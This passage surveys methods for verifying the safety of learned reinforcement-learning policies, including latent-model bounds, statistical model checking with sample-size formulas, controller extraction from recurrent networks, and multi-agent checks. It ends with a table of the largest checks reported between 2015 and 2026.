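Even a tight bound would apply only to the latent policy, not to the original, which may act differently. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it crucial that the latent policy performs well, because an operator can then use it instead of the original. They also argue that the latent policy can be more robust, because it takes the same action in all states with the same code, while the original may react to irrelevant details. In their view, a failed distillation shows that the original policy is fragile. They found it laborious to distil highly noise-sensitive policies for simulated robots, which suggests that the method works least well on the more demanding control tasks.

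The bound also covers only the average gap over the states that the latent policy visits. An average gap of 0.01 could mean a gap of 0.01 in every state, or a gap of 1 in one state out of a hundred and none in the rest. To bound the gap at a particular starting state, the 2024 paper multiplies the bound by the average episode length. If an episode lasts 200 steps, the starting state makes up only one in 200 of the states visited, so its gap could be 200 times the average. At γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 from the start would then require a transition loss of at most five in a million.

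Rare states are the hardest to cover, and they are often the ones that matter for safety. In *Distillation of RL Policies*, Delgrange and colleagues describe how a small error by the latent policy can lead to a state that the original policy never reaches, so the training data contain no examples of what to do there. They suggest training the original policy from random starting states, so that it can cope with a wider range of situations. They also suggest letting the latent policy choose some of the actions during data collection. They did this for Acrobot and the pendulum, starting with a share of one half and reducing it to zero. Both remedies improve the latent policy, but the bound is still an average.

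Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, acknowledges that current estimates of the error are conservative and often assume a fixed set of data or a fully explored environment. In his example, a delivery robot that has learned mostly in a warehouse's main corridor discovers a shortcut that could earn a high reward. Its latent model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the data contain no forklifts there. He proposes updating the error estimates while the robot operates and marking such routes as uncertified. This is part of a broader proposal for verified world models, and he doesn't report an experiment.

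### Combining policies for separate rooms

The bound for the starting state loosens as episodes get longer, which favours dividing a long task into short ones. In the 2024 study, Delgrange and colleagues divide an environment into rooms connected by doors. For each room and each exit, they train a policy to leave through that exit without hitting a moving obstacle. They train the latent model and the latent policy together from the start, instead of distilling a finished policy as they did before.

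A planner then chooses which exit to take in each room. It uses a small MDP with one state for failure and one for each ordered pair of neighbouring rooms, the one the agent has just left and the one it is entering. A 3×3 grid of rooms gives 25 states and a 10×10 grid gives 361, however complicated the rooms are inside. The probability of moving on is the latent policy's discounted probability of reaching the chosen exit safely. Multiplying these values along a route gives the correct discount for the whole trip, because leaving one room after i steps and the next after j steps gives γⁱ · γʲ = γⁱ⁺ʲ.

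The planner has to track where the agent came from, because the best exit can depend on the entrance. For example, an obstacle may block the way to the south door from the west door but not from the east door. Delgrange and colleagues prove that a planner that uses only the current room and the previous one can do as well as any other planner with the same set of room policies.

The method was tested in a grid world with obstacles that move between rooms and try to hit the agent. Deep Q-learning, a standard training method, failed to find a policy for the whole grid that reached the target, even with extra rewards to guide it. The combined controller reached the target with high probability, and its success rate was close to the rate the planner's model predicted.

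Composition can also compound errors. If a route leads through ten rooms and the latent models give each a success probability of 0.99, the predicted probability of completing the route is 0.90. If the true probability is 0.97 per room, the true probability for the route is only 0.74. Reusing a policy in several identical rooms adds another source of error, because the agent may enter them through different doors and in different positions than in training. Delgrange and colleagues estimate how often each entrance occurs by letting a planner choose exits at random. The method also requires someone to provide the map and divide the environment into rooms, which is easy for a building but much harder for a task like landing a spacecraft.

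*Deep SPI* (2025) instead uses the reward and transition losses to make training itself safer. Its algorithm keeps each new version of the policy close to the previous one, and the paper proves that, under this restriction, performance improves with each update. On Atari games, the algorithm matched and often outperformed proximal policy optimisation. The games are far larger environments than the five control tasks, but the guarantee concerns the return, and the paper doesn't compute the probability of a failure. It suggests formal methods, such as using the learned model to block unsafe actions, for future work.

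## Estimating the probability from simulated runs

Unlike chain building, region covers and latent models, statistical model checking does not require a model checker to store a list of states. A program simulates the system many times, counts the runs that fail and reports their share with an error bound. It keeps only the current run in memory, however many states the system has.

Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, apply this technique to neural policies. (Timo Gros is not the Gross who works on COOL-MC.) As in COOL-MC, the network picks the actions in a formally specified MDP. Instead of building the resulting Markov chain, a program called modes follows random paths through it:

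1. Modes passes the current state to the network, which returns an action.
2. Modes draws the next state at random, using the probabilities that the MDP gives for this action.
3. The two steps repeat until the run reaches the goal, fails or hits a step limit.

If the network picks an action that is unavailable in the current state, the run enters a "stalled" state and stays there, so such actions count against the network, unlike in the bridge study. Mazouni and colleagues point out that the network can be a black box, but the method still needs a formal, executable model of the environment.

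### How many runs an estimate takes

Let p be the true probability of failure and q the share of failures among n independent runs. Okamoto proved in 1959 that q exceeds p by e or more with a probability of at most exp(−2ne²). The same limit applies to underestimates, so the probability of an error of e or more in either direction is at most 2 · exp(−2ne²). Setting this equal to the accepted risk of a wrong result, d, and solving for n gives

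n = ln(2/d) / (2e²).

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, e = 0.01 and d = 0.05, so n = 3.689 / 0.0002, or about 18,450 runs. The formula doesn't include the number of states or the size of the network, so the same number of runs is enough for Frozen Lake and for a model with billions of states. According to *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025), statistical model checking easily handles models of that size.

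Reducing the error takes many more additional runs than raising the confidence. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% roughly doubles the number of runs to 38,000, but reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies the number by 100.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, consider Okamoto's bound correct but inefficient. They recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is computed directly from the binomial distribution and needs only about 9,700 runs for the same guarantee. They also found that many tools use normal approximations, whose intervals miss the true value more often than the stated confidence allows.

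### Rare failures

An error of 0.01 is far too large for a failure that should occur less than once in a million runs. With e set to one millionth, Okamoto's formula gives 1.8 trillion runs.

Far fewer are enough if none of them fails. A policy with failure probability p gets through n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a rate below one in a million at 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05 for p = 10⁻⁶, which requires

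n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 3.0 million runs.

A single failure among them raises the requirement to about 4.7 million.

Exact checking can compute very small probabilities without the huge number of runs that simulation needs to estimate them. The bridge policy has a 1.17 × 10⁻⁶ chance of exhausting its budget, and estimating that chance to within 10% would take about 330 million simulated runs. The best possible platelet policy has a risk of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and it would take ten billion runs without a failure just to show that the risk is no higher than that.

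### Racetrack

Gros and colleagues tested their method on Racetrack, originally a pen-and-paper game, in which a car starts from rest and has to cross a goal line without hitting a wall. The car's state consists of two coordinates, two velocity components and two markers that record whether it has crashed or reached the goal. At each step, the driver changes each velocity component by −1, 0 or 1, which gives nine actions. Sometimes the action fails and the car keeps its old velocity, as if the road were slippery. For example, a car at (5, 5) with velocity (2, 0) that accelerates by (0, 1) lands at (7, 6) if the action works and at (7, 5) if it fails.

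The networks have two hidden layers of 64 neurons each and 5,769 weights and biases in total. Their 15 inputs are the car's position and velocity, its distance from the nearest wall in eight directions, and three measures of its distance from the goal. Gros and colleagues estimated the car's probability of reaching the goal from every cell of the track and coloured each cell on a map by its estimate.

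These maps showed faults that did not appear in the training record. On a track called Barto-big, the average reward rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, while the probability of reaching the goal from an area near the start fell below 0.25. On a ring-shaped track, a network whose training episodes always began at the start line never learned to drive on the upper half, because it had first reached the goal by the lower route.

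To test how the method scales, Gros and colleagues replaced each cell of Barto-big with N × N smaller ones. The map grew from 30×33 cells at N = 1 to 150×165 at N = 5, and the MDP to almost 150 million states. They trained five networks for each size and ran the check from every cell, with an error of 0.01, 95% confidence and a limit of 10,000 steps per run. *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning* (Klauck, 2022) gives the timings for the same experiment, with actions that fail 10% of the time. The table shows approximate upper limits across all five map sizes.

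| Quality of the networks | Runs per starting cell | Time per starting cell | Time for a whole map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (20% of the best reward) | 1,250 | 15 s | 50 hours |
| Middling (50% of the best reward) | 2,500 | 100 s | 300 hours |
| Good | 5,000 | 140 s | 500 hours |

The number of runs hardly increased with the size of the map, but the time per starting cell increased linearly, mainly because a car needs more steps to cross a finer grid. The whole study took 158,377 processing hours, or about 18 years on one processor.

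The model that modes can simulate has 150 million states, 85 times as many as the largest chain COOL-MC has checked, but the simulated runs may visit only a small fraction of them. If 5,000 runs last 100 steps each, they visit at most 500,000 states, or 0.3% of the model.

### How training changes the cost

The poor networks were the quickest to check. Gros and colleagues also checked networks at several points during training and found that the checking time first rises and then falls. An untrained network crashes almost every time and a well-trained one almost always reaches the goal, so a few runs are enough to estimate the probability. Partly trained networks need more runs because their outcomes vary more from run to run.

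Under the usual normal approximation, an interval of ±0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 9,600 runs if the true probability is 0.5, 1,800 if it is 0.95 and 380 if it is 0.99. Averaged over all cells, the checks took about 5 to 35 seconds per cell, depending on the stage of training.

The run counts in the table are well below 18,450, so modes must have stopped early when the results varied little. Stopping early can weaken the guarantee. Budde and colleagues explain that if a program recalculates its interval after every run and stops once the interval is narrow enough, the interval can miss the true value too often, even if each interval would be correct for a fixed number of runs. This happens because the program tends to stop when the sample happens to look uniform. A safe alternative is to use some runs for a rough estimate and then fix the number of further runs in advance.

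### Comparison with exhaustive checking

On maps of the original size, the exhaustive model checker mcsta could analyse the full MDP and calculate the best result any policy can achieve. Gros and colleagues used it for a stress test on Barto-big in which actions failed 50% of the time, compared with 20% in training. The network matched the optimum only near the goal line and did much worse elsewhere. Sampling the network alone would not have shown whether any policy could do better at that failure rate.

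MoGym, a toolset from 2022, makes such comparisons easier. According to Klauck, it turns a formal model in the JANI format into a standard training environment and later samples the trained network on the same model. In a Racetrack example, the best network reached the goal with an estimated probability of 97.30%, against an optimum of 99.99%. In another example, where a car crosses a city with traffic lights, the estimate was 86.57%, which is above the optimum of 86.45% but well within the permitted error of one percentage point. The obstacle on the other two benchmarks, a lift problem and a network protocol, was that training failed, rather than any limit on checking.

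These comparisons are between a network's estimated result and the optimum, not an exact result for the same network. But a rough calculation suggests that exact checking might have been possible even on the largest Racetrack map. Once the network has fixed the action, each state has at most two successors, so a chain of 150 million states has at most 300 million transitions, which take up about 4.8 GB. At the 451 states per second that COOL-MC achieved on its 12×12 grid, building the chain would take about 92 hours. That is much longer than the 140 seconds for one starting cell, but less than the 500 hours that sampling from every cell could take, and the chain would also cover every velocity.

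Sampling can require more network calls than an exact check. On the 11×11 collision-avoidance grid, a run lasts 546 steps on average before a collision. Following 18,450 runs to the end would take about 10 million calls, while COOL-MC needed one call for each of the 1,771,561 states. Sampling saves work when the chain has far more states than the simulated runs have steps in total.

### Sampling without a formal model

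In Pac-Man, the state records the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and which food pills remain, so each additional pill doubles the number of combinations. Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues (2023), in *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS*, say that exhaustive tools such as PRISM and Storm cannot handle the game. They trained networks to imitate a slower search algorithm and used statistical model checking to estimate the reward the networks earn. Where a network fell short of the algorithm, they generated more training examples.

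Sampling does not require a formal model, because a simulator can also produce the runs. In *PyDSMC* (2025), Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues presented a tool that samples a trained policy in any environment with the standard Gymnasium interface. They tested it on eight environments, including simulated robots and the original Atari game *Breakout*. The table gives some of their results. Each time listed covers all the properties they checked in that environment.

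| Environment | Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly generated racetracks | probability of hitting a wall | 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.09 | 2 min |
| Half Cheetah, a running robot | probability of a negative total reward | 0.009 | 0.0049 to 0.0131 | 2 min |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | steps per episode | 780 | 760 to 799 | 33 min |
| Humanoid, a walking robot | steps per episode | 937 | 914 to 960 | 12 min |
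| *Breakout* | steps until the first lost life | 259 | 252 to 266 | 10 h 38 min |

No exact or region-based check has handled environments close to this scale. The Humanoid episodes are more than 100 times as long as the seven steps that MOSAIC checked for cartpole. A game of *Breakout* lasts about 26,500 steps on average, so the 10,000 games in the test contain about 265 million steps.

But all the probabilities here are fairly large, and PyDSMC by default uses the normal approximations that Budde and colleagues criticise. The problem with these approximations is clearest in a grid world with moving obstacles, where the tool reported a collision probability of 0.0, with an interval from 0.0 to 0.0. It had reached the required precision after the first 1,000 runs. If none of 1,000 runs contains a collision, the normal interval shrinks to a single point at zero, although a collision rate of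 0.3% would be compatible with the result. PyDSMC also offers sound methods, including the Clopper–Pearson interval, but the user has to request them.

Without a formal model, one also cannot calculate the optimum, and the result applies to whatever the simulator does, including its bugs. Gros and colleagues see the training curve as the main alternative for their purpose, but it is less reliable. On the benchmarks they examined closely, the reward recorded during training mostly lay outside the confidence interval for the policy's actual reward. The version of the policy that looked best in training was often not the best.

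No later study appears to have sampled a neural policy on a larger formal model than the 150-million-state Racetrack from 2022. The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of states, so sampling on a larger model would prove little.

### Certainty, starting states and horizons

At 95% confidence, up to one sampled interval in 20 misses the true value, so someone who checks many starting states should expect several misses. Barto-big has 990 cells at its original size. If all of them were on the track, about 50 estimates could be off by more than the stated error. D'Argenio and colleagues correct for this by dividing the accepted risk of error among the estimates. For 990 cells, Okamoto's formula then gives about 53,000 runs per cell instead of 18,450, which is still feasible.

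Choosing starting states is harder. An exact check of a chain gives the probability for every state at once, while each sampled estimate applies to one starting state. The Racetrack maps cover every starting cell, but only for a car at rest. When Klauck and colleagues also started cars at other velocities, they found that a network cut a corner and crashed just before the goal. Collecting these data for the smallest map took 17 hours on 25 virtual machines.

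Unbounded requirements cause a different problem, because a simulation has to stop. A run that has neither crashed nor reached the goal might still do either. To rule this out, the program must recognise when the run has entered a set of states it can never leave. Budde and colleagues note that this can require storing as many states as the model contains, which removes simulation's memory advantage. Most tools therefore recognise only single states with no way out, and set a step limit for everything else. The limit can hide a crash that is certain in the long run, as with the random Crazy Climber policy. With a one-in-a-million chance of crashing at each step, only about 1% of runs crash within 10,000 steps.

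Gros and colleagues acknowledge that rare events can greatly increase the number of runs needed. Their main response is that the runs are independent, so any number of processors can share them, and that graphics processors can speed up the network itself. This makes three million runs realistic for a fast simulator. If each run lasts 50 steps and each step takes a millisecond, the runs take about 42 hours on one processor and less than half an hour on 100. With a language model that takes a second per action, they would take almost five years on one processor and 17 days on 100.

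Importance splitting, which modes also supports, reduces the number of runs needed by copying a run whenever it gets closer to a failure. If a crash requires three stages in succession, each with a probability of 0.01, its probability is one in a million, but a program can estimate each stage's probability from thousands of runs. However, someone has to define what counts as getting closer. A network that drives well everywhere except in one unusual state may fail without passing through any intermediate stages at which runs could be copied.

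Klauck also concedes that critical software often needs much lower error rates than those in the Racetrack study, which was meant to demonstrate the method, not to produce a safe driver. Gros and colleagues left larger networks, image inputs and partly hidden states for future work. The method has since been tested on the video game *Breakout*. Partly hidden states should not prevent sampling, since a simulation can carry a recurrent network's memory from step to step.

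## Policies with memory and tasks with several agents

An exhaustive check stays finite only because different histories can lead to the same state. For example, a robot might drive round a circular track of ten cells, trying to move one cell clockwise at each step but slipping one cell anticlockwise half the time. It has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible histories of 20 steps and about 1.1 trillion of 40 steps, but the Markov chain has only ten states. A robot that moves clockwise and then slips ends up back where it started, as does one that slips and then moves clockwise. If the policy looks only at the current cell, both robots have the same probabilities for everything that happens next, so COOL-MC stores the cell once.

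A recurrent neural network prevents this merging. It carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next, and its action depends on them as well as on the current input. Even a single number h can be enough. Suppose h starts at 0, and at each step the network halves it and then adds 1 if the robot moved clockwise. Moving clockwise and then slipping gives h = 0.5, while slipping first and then moving clockwise gives h = 1. The robot ends in the same cell either way, but the network may now act differently, so the chain needs two states. The binary digits of h record the whole sequence of moves, so all 1,048,576 histories of 20 steps end in different combinations of cell and h. Rounding limits the number of states in principle, but a layer of 32 numbers with 32 bits each still has up to 2¹⁰²⁴ hidden states.

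Simpler kinds of memory give much smaller chains. A policy that remembers only whether it has slipped an even or an odd number of times gives a chain of 20 states. It is a finite-state controller, which has a fixed set of memory nodes and rules for moving between them. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) states that a controller with N nodes on a model with S states induces a chain of at most S · N states, which a model checker can solve in polynomial time. It also states that a policy that may use its whole history induces an infinite chain, in which each state is a pair of a model state and a history.

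### Why agents need memory

Agents need memory mostly because they cannot observe the full state. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation instead of the state, and several states may produce the same observation. Partial observability alone does not cause a state explosion, because a network that reacts only to its current observation still picks a fixed action in each state, though such a network may perform badly.

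Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, give an example where an agent must reach a target with probability at least 0.9, but three states look identical to it. An agent that always goes up succeeds with probability 1/3, but a controller with two memory nodes meets the requirement by alternating between up and down.

One remedy, which Gross suggested for sepsis treatment, is to add the relevant history to the state, but the number of states can then grow quickly. The largest task that Carr and colleagues checked has 256 observations and four moves, so each remembered step can multiply the number of states by up to 1,024, and three remembered steps by up to about a billion. Many of these combinations never occur, and a controller with nine nodes was enough for this task.

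### Extracting a finite controller

Carr and colleagues obtain such a controller from a trained recurrent network in four steps:

1. They insert a bottleneck of B neurons, each of which can only output −1, 0 or 1. This compresses the hidden state into one of at most 3ᴮ codes.
2. They run the modified network on the task and record which code follows which, given the action and the next observation. Each code that occurs becomes a memory node.
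3. They query the network for its action probabilities at every combination of node and observation.
4. They combine the controller with the POMDP and pass the resulting Markov chain to PRISM.

If the controller misses the requirement, the method examines its choices in the states that contribute to the failure. Nearly uniform choices suggest that the network has not learned which action to take, so the method trains it further on runs from those states. If the choices are definite, the method allows the controller more memory nodes.

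Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use larger models and extract the controller in two other ways. The first arranges about a million recorded steps in a tree, with one node for each distinct history, and merges two nodes if the network's later choices show no statistically significant difference. The second trains another recurrent network to imitate the original, with a memory that can take only a few values, usually three.

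The table shows the largest models from both studies. The 2026 rows use the second extraction method. The number of pairs is the number of states multiplied by the number of memory nodes, so the actual chains may be smaller.

| Study | Task | States in model | Memory nodes | Pairs, at most | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carr and colleagues | Navigation (10) | 10,000 | 8 | 80,000 | 0.90 |
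| Carr and colleagues | Navigation (20) | 160,000 | 9 | 1.44 million | 0.98 |
| Hudák and colleagues | Intercept | 130,000 | 3 | 390,000 | 0.99 |
| Hudák and colleagues | Evade | 314,000 | 3 | 942,000 | 0.84 |
| Hudák and colleagues | Drone | 520,000 | 3 | 1.56 million | 0.58 |

The statistical method gave five nodes for the drone task, or up to 2.6 million pairs. If most of these pairs are reachable, the resulting chain is larger than COOL-MC's largest checked chain, which has 1,771,561 states. However, the drone chain describes a controller that imitates a network, while COOL-MC's chain describes the network itself.

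Most of the time goes into training rather than checking. The largest navigation task took 8,173 seconds, including ten rounds of retraining, but a 25×25 grid with only 625 states took 6,514 seconds. In the 2026 study, training took about 23 minutes and extraction took two to eight minutes.

A controller can perform worse than the original network. In simulations, the original networks' success rates were 1.00 for Intercept, 0.85 for Evade and 0.61 for Drone, so the controllers lost at most 0.03 on these tasks. Harder problems need more memory. Hudák and colleagues also trained networks for whole families of models, such as 7,056 versions of an obstacle-avoidance task with up to 45,000 states each, and computed each controller's result on the worst version. On this task, the gap between network and controller grew as the network improved. An imitating network without the memory limit closed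 the gap, so the limit caused it.

Carr and colleagues report results within 2% of the optimum, which is about right for their four smallest maze and grid tasks. On the next size up, the expected cost was 9% to 10% higher than the best a conventional solver found. On larger mazes and grids, the solvers ran out of memory, so there are no solver results to compare with.

As with the distilled latent policies, the guarantee covers only the controller that replaces the network. The original network may act differently after a history that the recorded runs did not include, and neither study bounds how often this happens. But the controller runs on the exact model of the environment, so the probability computed for it does not have the unknown modelling error that made the latent-model bounds uninformative.

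### Sampling the hidden states

*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents RNN-ProVe, which keeps the original network but checks a narrower property. For one environment state at a time, it estimates the share of hidden states that could occur there in which the network would pick a forbidden action, such as driving into an obstacle.

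During training, the program records which hidden states occur in which environment states. It then trains a classifier to recognise feasible pairs. To check a state, it draws random hidden states, discards those the classifier rejects, runs the policy network on the rest and counts the forbidden actions.

The guarantee is statistical, and its stated error is the sum of the classifier's measured error rate, the uncertainty in that measurement and the sampling error. If the measured error rate is 1% and the other two are 2% each, the total is five percentage points. At 99.9% confidence, this takes about 10,400 examples to test the classifier and the same number of accepted hidden states.

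The table gives average results at 99% confidence, each from a million random hidden states. The comparison method uses the same classifier but calculates the share exhaustively. In the navigation tasks, the agent sees only the neighbouring cells. In the box-pushing tasks, two agents must push a box together, and each sees only the cell in front of it. The forbidden behaviour there is failing to push when in position.

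| Task | Recurrent units | Forbidden share | Stated error (points) | Time | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4×4 | 4 | 1.42% | 1.0 | 0.027 s | 1.43% in 216 s |
| Navigation, 8×8 | 8 | 13.37% | 1.05 | 0.021 s | 13.01% in 1,051 s |
| Navigation, 16×16 | 12 | 0.79% | 2.61 | 0.022 s | stopped after 45 min |
| Box pushing, 10×10 | 16 | 1.18% | 1.76 | 0.018 s | not applicable |
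| Box pushing, 20×20 | 32 | 1.73% | 2.12 | 0.048 s | not applicable |

The times evidently exclude the time spent training the classifier. In the last three rows, the stated error is larger than the estimate, so the true share could be zero.

The 13% on the 8×8 grid counts every feasible hidden state equally, however often it arises, and covers a single decision, so it is not the share of runs that end in a collision. For two agents, RNN-ProVe checks each separately and reports the worse result, so it doesn't calculate how often they fail as a team.

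The error bound also depends heavily on the classifier. Without it, the bound from sampling on the smallest grid was 23.87% instead of 1.42%, because most random hidden states never occur. On the 16×16 grid, the classifier was wrong on 1.64% of its test examples and accepted about 127,000 of the million random hidden states. If it wrongly accepted 1.64% of the million, 13% of the accepted states would be wrong, and the true error could be far above the stated 2.61 points.

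### How states multiply with each agent

Each additional agent adds its own variables, so on a 10×10 grid it can multiply the number of states by 100, as an added obstacle does. It also multiplies the number of joint actions, so five agents with four moves each have 4⁵ = 1,024 in every state. Trained networks together pick one joint action per state, so the chain leaves out the others. The number of states still multiplies unless the policies keep the agents to a small part of the grid.

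*Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues, 2023) extended COOL-MC to agents that act at the same time. At each new state, the program computes each agent's observation, queries each network and combines the outputs into one joint action. The rest of the procedure treats the team as a single agent.

They also let an attacker tamper with the observations. The attack shifts each number an agent observes up or down by a fixed amount, in whichever direction increases the network's loss for the action it would otherwise choose. A second network, the denoiser, then estimates the original observation and passes the estimate to the policy network. The attack and the denoiser depend only on the current observation, so the team still has one joint action per state and the model needs no extra states. The resulting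 probability is exact for this attack, but another attack would produce a different chain.

The three test tasks were a factory where machines share jobs and 10% of operations are delayed, a railway with several trains, and the dining philosophers, a classic resource-sharing problem. Gross and colleagues report that their method scaled better than building the full MDP. The method requires memoryless agents whose observations together determine the full state. For checking alone, the second condition looks stricter than necessary, since memoryless agents take a fixed joint action in each state even if their observations don't fully determine it.

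The turn-based study by Gross, which includes the Pokémon battles, first appeared at a conference in 2023, before its 2025 release. Only one agent acts at a time, so there are no joint actions. The method also assumes that agents are memoryless and see the full state. The largest chain it completed, for the Pokémon endgame, had 6,720 states.

The same study checked up to 100 agents on a bandit task, in which agents choose between options with uncertain payoffs. The chain under the trained policies had only 100 states. Conventional checking of the full MDP handled at most 23 agents, with 100,663,296 states. That is 12 · 2²³, which fits a doubling with each agent. At that rate, the full MDP for 100 agents would have more than 10³¹ states. Gross could check 100 agents on this task because their policies reach so few states, but could not finish checking a full battle between two agents.

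Some of the same researchers have since turned to testing for agents that act simultaneously. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) gives the exponential growth of joint states and actions as a reason why each test run matters. Its method compares the total reward that each agent's network predicts from a starting position, and runs only the cases where the predictions differ greatly. Because the agents share one reward, a large difference suggests that they will fail to cooperate. In a task with two separately trained agents, 22.3% of failures began with a large difference, compared with about 10% of all runs. In another game, most failures had no such difference at any step. The method finds failures more efficiently, but it doesn't calculate the probability that the team is safe.

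No published study appears to have calculated an exact failure probability for a team of recurrent agents. Extracting a finite-state controller from each agent's policy would make the Markov chain finite, but each state would have to record every agent's memory node as well as its position. Three agents on a 10×10 grid have a million possible joint positions, so with three memory nodes each, the chain could have 27 million states. With five such agents, memory would multiply the number of states by 243.

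## The record from year to year

The first learned policies to be checked probabilistically were robot controllers. Between 2013 and 2016, researchers based mainly at the University of Genoa trained these controllers by reinforcement learning, checked them with probabilistic model checkers and corrected the ones that failed. One of their Markov chains had more than a million states, and the models checked for neural policies did not clearly exceed that size until 2022.

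### Learned robot controllers

*Ensuring safety of policies learned by reinforcement* (2013) describes an experiment in which the iCub, a humanoid research robot, had to reach for objects near obstacles. The robot learned its policy in a simulator, where collisions do no damage. A program then used model checkers to find the behaviour that made collisions too likely, and corrected it.

Pathak, Metta and Tacchella (2014), in *Is verification a requisite for safe adaptive robots?*, argued that better training cannot replace this last step. A robot that learns to pursue several objectives at once may still behave unsafely in some situations. Learning methods designed for safety produce deterministic policies, which Pathak and colleagues consider less flexible or less effective in practice. They instead state the safety requirement in PCTL and repair the policy until it complies. This approach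 works under certain restrictions on the state space.

*Evaluating probabilistic model checking tools for verification of robot control policies*, by Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella, compared the model checkers PRISM, MRMC and COMICS on real and simulated robots that navigate, manipulate objects or reach for them. *Testing a learn-verify-repair approach for safe human-robot interaction* (2015) extended the approach to robots that interact with people, and called the earlier test cases "relatively simple and confined". A related project in 2016 combined reinforcement learning with static analysis and runtime monitoring to make a humanoid's scripted routine for standing up safer and more stable.

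The million-state chain comes from a 2015 study of the repair step. Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues, in *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*, used reinforcement learning to produce a policy for a robot that has to cross a square grid without entering any "fatal" state. Their program then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the probability of reaching a fatal state from every state.
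2. Stop if this probability is low enough at the start.
3. Otherwise, find a state on the most probable path to danger, and shift some probability there from riskier next states to safer ones.
4. Return to the first step.

A small example from Pathak and colleagues shows why changing the policy in one state can lower the risk in others. A ball moves at random between two places, and a robot tries to catch it, but a catch at place 2 is dangerous. If the robot also moves at random, half of all catches are dangerous. Suppose the robot, whenever it is at place 1, instead stays there with probability 0.7 rather than 0.5. The risk of a dangerous catch then falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when the robot is at place 1 and the ball at place 2. It falls to 4/9 when their positions are swapped, because the robot may pass through place 1 later. They prove that such a change never raises the risk in any state.

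On grids of up to 256×256 cells, the program reduced the risk from 13–19% to 0.1% or less. On the 1024×1024 grid, whose chain has 1,048,577 states and 8.4 million transitions, the model checkers became very slow. With a check after every change, the program made only three changes before the 45-minute limit. With a check after every 100 changes, it lowered the risk from 10.5% to 3.6%, still far above the target of 0.1%.

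Checking time grew faster than the number of states. Each doubling of the grid's width and height, from 64×64 to 128×128 cells and then to 256×256, quadrupled the number of states and made each check take about six times as long. This is probably because value iteration passes information from each cell to its neighbours, so a wider grid needs more rounds before the danger of a distant cell affects the value at the start.

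The policy was probably a table of action probabilities rather than a neural network, because the program can change the probabilities in one state without affecting any other state. That is easy in a table, but in a network each weight influences the action in many states. The 2015 chain therefore counts as a large check of a learned policy but not of a neural one.

### The largest checks found

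No survey confirms a maximum for any of these methods, so the table gives the largest checks found and some smaller recent ones for comparison. A "pair" is a model state combined with a memory node, and the pair counts are upper limits.

| Year | Study | Task | Size of model | Policy | Horizon | Time and memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Pathak and colleagues | robot on a grid | 1,048,577 concrete states | probably a table | no limit | 378 s for three rounds of checks, 32 GB | exact |
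| 2020 | Bacci and Parker | pendulum | about 225,000 regions | 3 × 64 neurons | 7 steps | 50 min, 64 GB | upper bound |
| 2020 | Carr and colleagues | navigation | 1.44 million pairs | controller from a recurrent network | no limit | 136 min with training | exact for the controller |
| 2021 | Katz and colleagues | aircraft warnings, reduced task | 12 million cells | 5 × 25 neurons | 40 steps | 106 min | upper bound |
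| 2021 | Delgrange and colleagues | Lunar Lander | 65,536 latent states | latent policy | discounted | not comparable | average error bound |
| 2022 | Gross and colleagues | collision avoidance | 1,771,561 concrete states | 4 × 512 neurons | no limit | 70 min, 8 GB | exact |
| 2022 | Bacci and Parker | cruise control | 24,184 regions | 2 × 64 neurons, random choice | 7 steps | 176 min | upper bound |
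| 2022 | Gros and colleagues | Racetrack | 150 million states, sampled | 2 × 64 neurons | 10,000 steps | up to 140 s per starting cell | statistical estimate |
| 2024 | Gross and Spieker | Crazy Climber | 40,960 concrete states | network with random choice | no limit | 22 min | exact |
| 2025 | Gross | Pokémon endgame | 6,720 concrete states | two networks | whole battle | 7 min | exact |
| 2025 | Peper and colleagues | Mountain Car | 1,008 tiles | vision network and policy network | 200 steps | 5 min | statistical bound |
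| 2026 | Gross | three bridges | about 28,000 concrete states | 4 × 512 neurons | 20 years | 51 s, 16 GB | exact |
| 2026 | Hudák and colleagues | drone | 2.6 million pairs | controller from a recurrent network | no limit | about 30 min with training | exact for the controller |

The table leaves out the language models that COOL-MC queried in 2025, because their size has little to do with how much a solver can handle.

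The three largest numbers in the table count different things: states that a simulator could sample without storing them, cells used mostly to tighten a bound, and pairs that describe a controller imitating a network. For checking a neural policy itself with every reachable state in memory, the record is still 1,771,561 states, set in 2022.

### Growth by measure

That number is almost eight times the 225,000 regions of 2020, an increase by a factor of 2.8 a year over two years. At that rate, the largest chain in 2026 would have had about 110 million states. The largest new one found has about 28,000, roughly 4,000 times fewer. The projection fails partly because it compares a count of regions with a count of exact states.

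Separate comparisons give very different rates:

| Measure | Earlier value | Later value | Ratio | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete states, any learned policy | 1,048,577 (2015) | 1,771,561 (2022) | 1.7 | +8% |
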